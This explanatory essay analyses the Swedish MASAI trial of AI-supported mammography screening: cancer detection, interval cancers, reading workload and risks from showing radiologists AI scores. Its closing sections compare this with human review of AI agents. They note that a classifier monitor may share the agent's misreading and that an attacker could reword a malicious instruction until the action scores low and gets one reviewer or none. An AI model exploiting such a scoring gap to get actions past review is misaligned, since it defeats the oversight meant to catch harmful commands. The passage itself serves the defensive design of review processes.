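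In the first experiment, people searched for faint letter Ts on a noisy background. They probably found more with catch trials (the odds were about 9 to 1), but the evidence that sensitivity (*d′*) improved was weak, at about 3 to 1. They also took longer to decide that an image had no target, 22.8 seconds on average compared with 13.5, so the two methods didn't take equal effort.

The second experiment used blurred ovals that looked more like tumours. Catch trials again probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and sensitivity was about the same as with double screening. That rate would mean recalling about 200 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 29 in the Dutch programme. The researchers therefore advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of untrained people, so the results are weak evidence of how radiologists would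 perform, but they suggest that catch trials mainly make people more willing to report a target.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, only the mammograms most likely to show cancer went to a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and the results for the first 80,000 women.

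An AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. The system flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

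*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, on interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

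| | Double reading | AI-supported reading | AI relative to double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 | |
| Per 1,000 women | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 | |
| Share of women | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
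| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 | |
| Per 1,000 women | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. They also did 44% fewer readings, because only 7.2% of the women in the AI group had a score of 10. The trial didn't measure the time saved, which may be less than 44% because high-risk images probably take longer to read.

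### Why interval cancers are the stronger test

The number of cancers found at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. It can also rise through overdiagnosis, when radiologists find cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers in the AI group, 33 were of the lowest grade. The clearest sign of overdiagnosis would have been an increase in low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and there was no such increase.

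Interval cancers are found regardless of what the radiologist decided, often because the woman notices a lump. They also tend to be more aggressive, so missing them does more harm.

Gommers and colleagues calculate sensitivity, the medical term for the share of cancers found, by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. This measure is different from *d′*. Sensitivity was 80.5% (95% interval 76.4% to 84.2%) with AI and 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) without, so the miss rates were 19.5% and 26.2%.

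But finding more cancers at screening lowers this miss rate even if interval cancers don't become rarer. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its miss rate would still have fallen to 21.6% (93/(338 + 93)). So more than two thirds of the improvement could have occurred without preventing any interval cancers.

The fall from 93 interval cancers to 82 could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. This is good evidence that cutting the readings by almost half did not make screening much worse, but only weak evidence that screening missed fewer cancers.

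Interval cancers over 20 mm fell from 48 to 38, and those of aggressive subtypes fell from 59 to 43. These falls are encouraging, but the researchers report no statistical test of them.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening round, or never. Finding a cancer a round earlier can still help the woman. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team plans to study the next round, which should show whether early detection leaves fewer cancers to find then. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

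A larger trial could narrow the uncertainty about interval cancers. England launched one in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Allocation and assistance

The AI system decided how many people read each image and helped them read it. The comparison group used AI for neither, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Assigning fewer second readers shouldn't by itself increase the number of cancers found. The marks, the visible scores or the instruction to recall extra-high-risk women probably explain the increase.

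Other studies support that explanation, though they covered different programmes and groups of women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it, and recalled about as many women. In a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

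The interim MASAI results suggest why removing most second readings may have done little harm. The table covers the AI group at that stage, except for 306 women whose mammograms the system failed to score.

| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Single readers found 36 cancers among 36,815 women. If second readers had added 13%, as in the Netherlands, they would have found about five more, or one for every 7,500 or so additional readings. The Dutch second readers found one for every 1,200. The estimate of five could be too low, because the Swedish readers knew the scores and may have missed more cancers in the low-risk images than a Dutch first reader would have.

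A trial with four groups could separate the AI's two roles by using it only to allocate readers, only to assist them, for both or for neither. Lång's team is running a cheaper partial test by applying the same AI system to the comparison group's mammograms. In both groups, two radiologists read the images with a score of 10, so a difference in results for those images would suggest that the assistance caused it. For lower scores, the groups would still differ in both the number of readers and the help they had.

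### Cancers with low scores

If an image containing a cancer scores 1 to 7, it gets no second reader and no marks, and the radiologist knows that the system considers it low risk. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores because they expected this to reduce false alarms on low-risk images and missed cancers on high-risk ones. But expecting few cancers could also make radiologists miss more of those in low-risk images, as in the baggage searches. The researchers accepted this risk in a group where radiologists found one cancer per 5,000 women.

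*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave only 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. The other 55% scored lower, so under the MASAI rule only one person would have read each of those mammograms.

A second reader might not have found many of them, though. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers from a form of mammography that produces images in slices. Nineteen had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists who knew about the later cancers reviewed the screening images and classed 12 of those 19 as true negatives. More scrutiny would probably not have helped with those 12, but it might have helped with some of the other seven.

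Detection can also rise overall while falling for one kind of cancer. MASAI radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the system might tend to give them low scores, but an earlier study didn't support that. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23.

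Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the system flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall most of them, so they did not simply follow its high scores. This result doesn't show whether they were equally willing to doubt a low score. Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer.

Women's reports of symptoms, such as a lump, provided a check that didn't depend on the score. In the interim results, these reports led to 114 of the 440 recalls after a single reading.

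### Differences from reviewing an AI agent

The AI system in MASAI scores mammograms, which it had no part in making. People who review an agent are checking an AI system's work, often with the help of a classifier built on a similar model. The classifier may approve a harmful command because it misread the user's request in the same way the agent did. In mammography, the cause of a cancer has no comparable link to the cause of a low score.

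The 16 MASAI radiologists were also specialists who read images in dedicated sessions, and most read thousands a year. The Swedish results could therefore overestimate how well a single reviewer, who may be busy with other work, would judge low-risk commands. All 16 worked at one site, so the results may not apply even to less experienced radiologists.

MASAI could measure missed cancers because later evidence usually showed which women had cancer. Biopsies confirmed cancers in women whom radiologists had recalled, and Sweden's cancer registry recorded those that appeared afterwards. A software team could do something similar by randomly assigning one or two reviewers to low-scoring changes, then counting the faults that appear within a fixed period. But a leaked password may never cause a visible fault, so this count would miss some of the worst errors.

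Software updates change these scores too. In Norway, a newer version of Transpara raised the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%. Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms to test later versions on cases with known outcomes. A team that reviews agents could keep a similar set of past actions, but it would go out of date with each new agent, because a new agent changes the actions under review, while new screening software doesn't change the cancers.

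The rate of one cancer per 5,000 women in MASAI's low-risk group is a reasonable guide to the next 5,000 similar women, because tumours do not change in response to how they are scored. But someone attacking an AI agent can reword a malicious instruction until the resulting action looks routine, and would have good reason to aim for the group that gets one reviewer or none. A low rate of dangerous actions among an agent's low-scoring commands could therefore rise as soon as an attacker learns how the scoring works.
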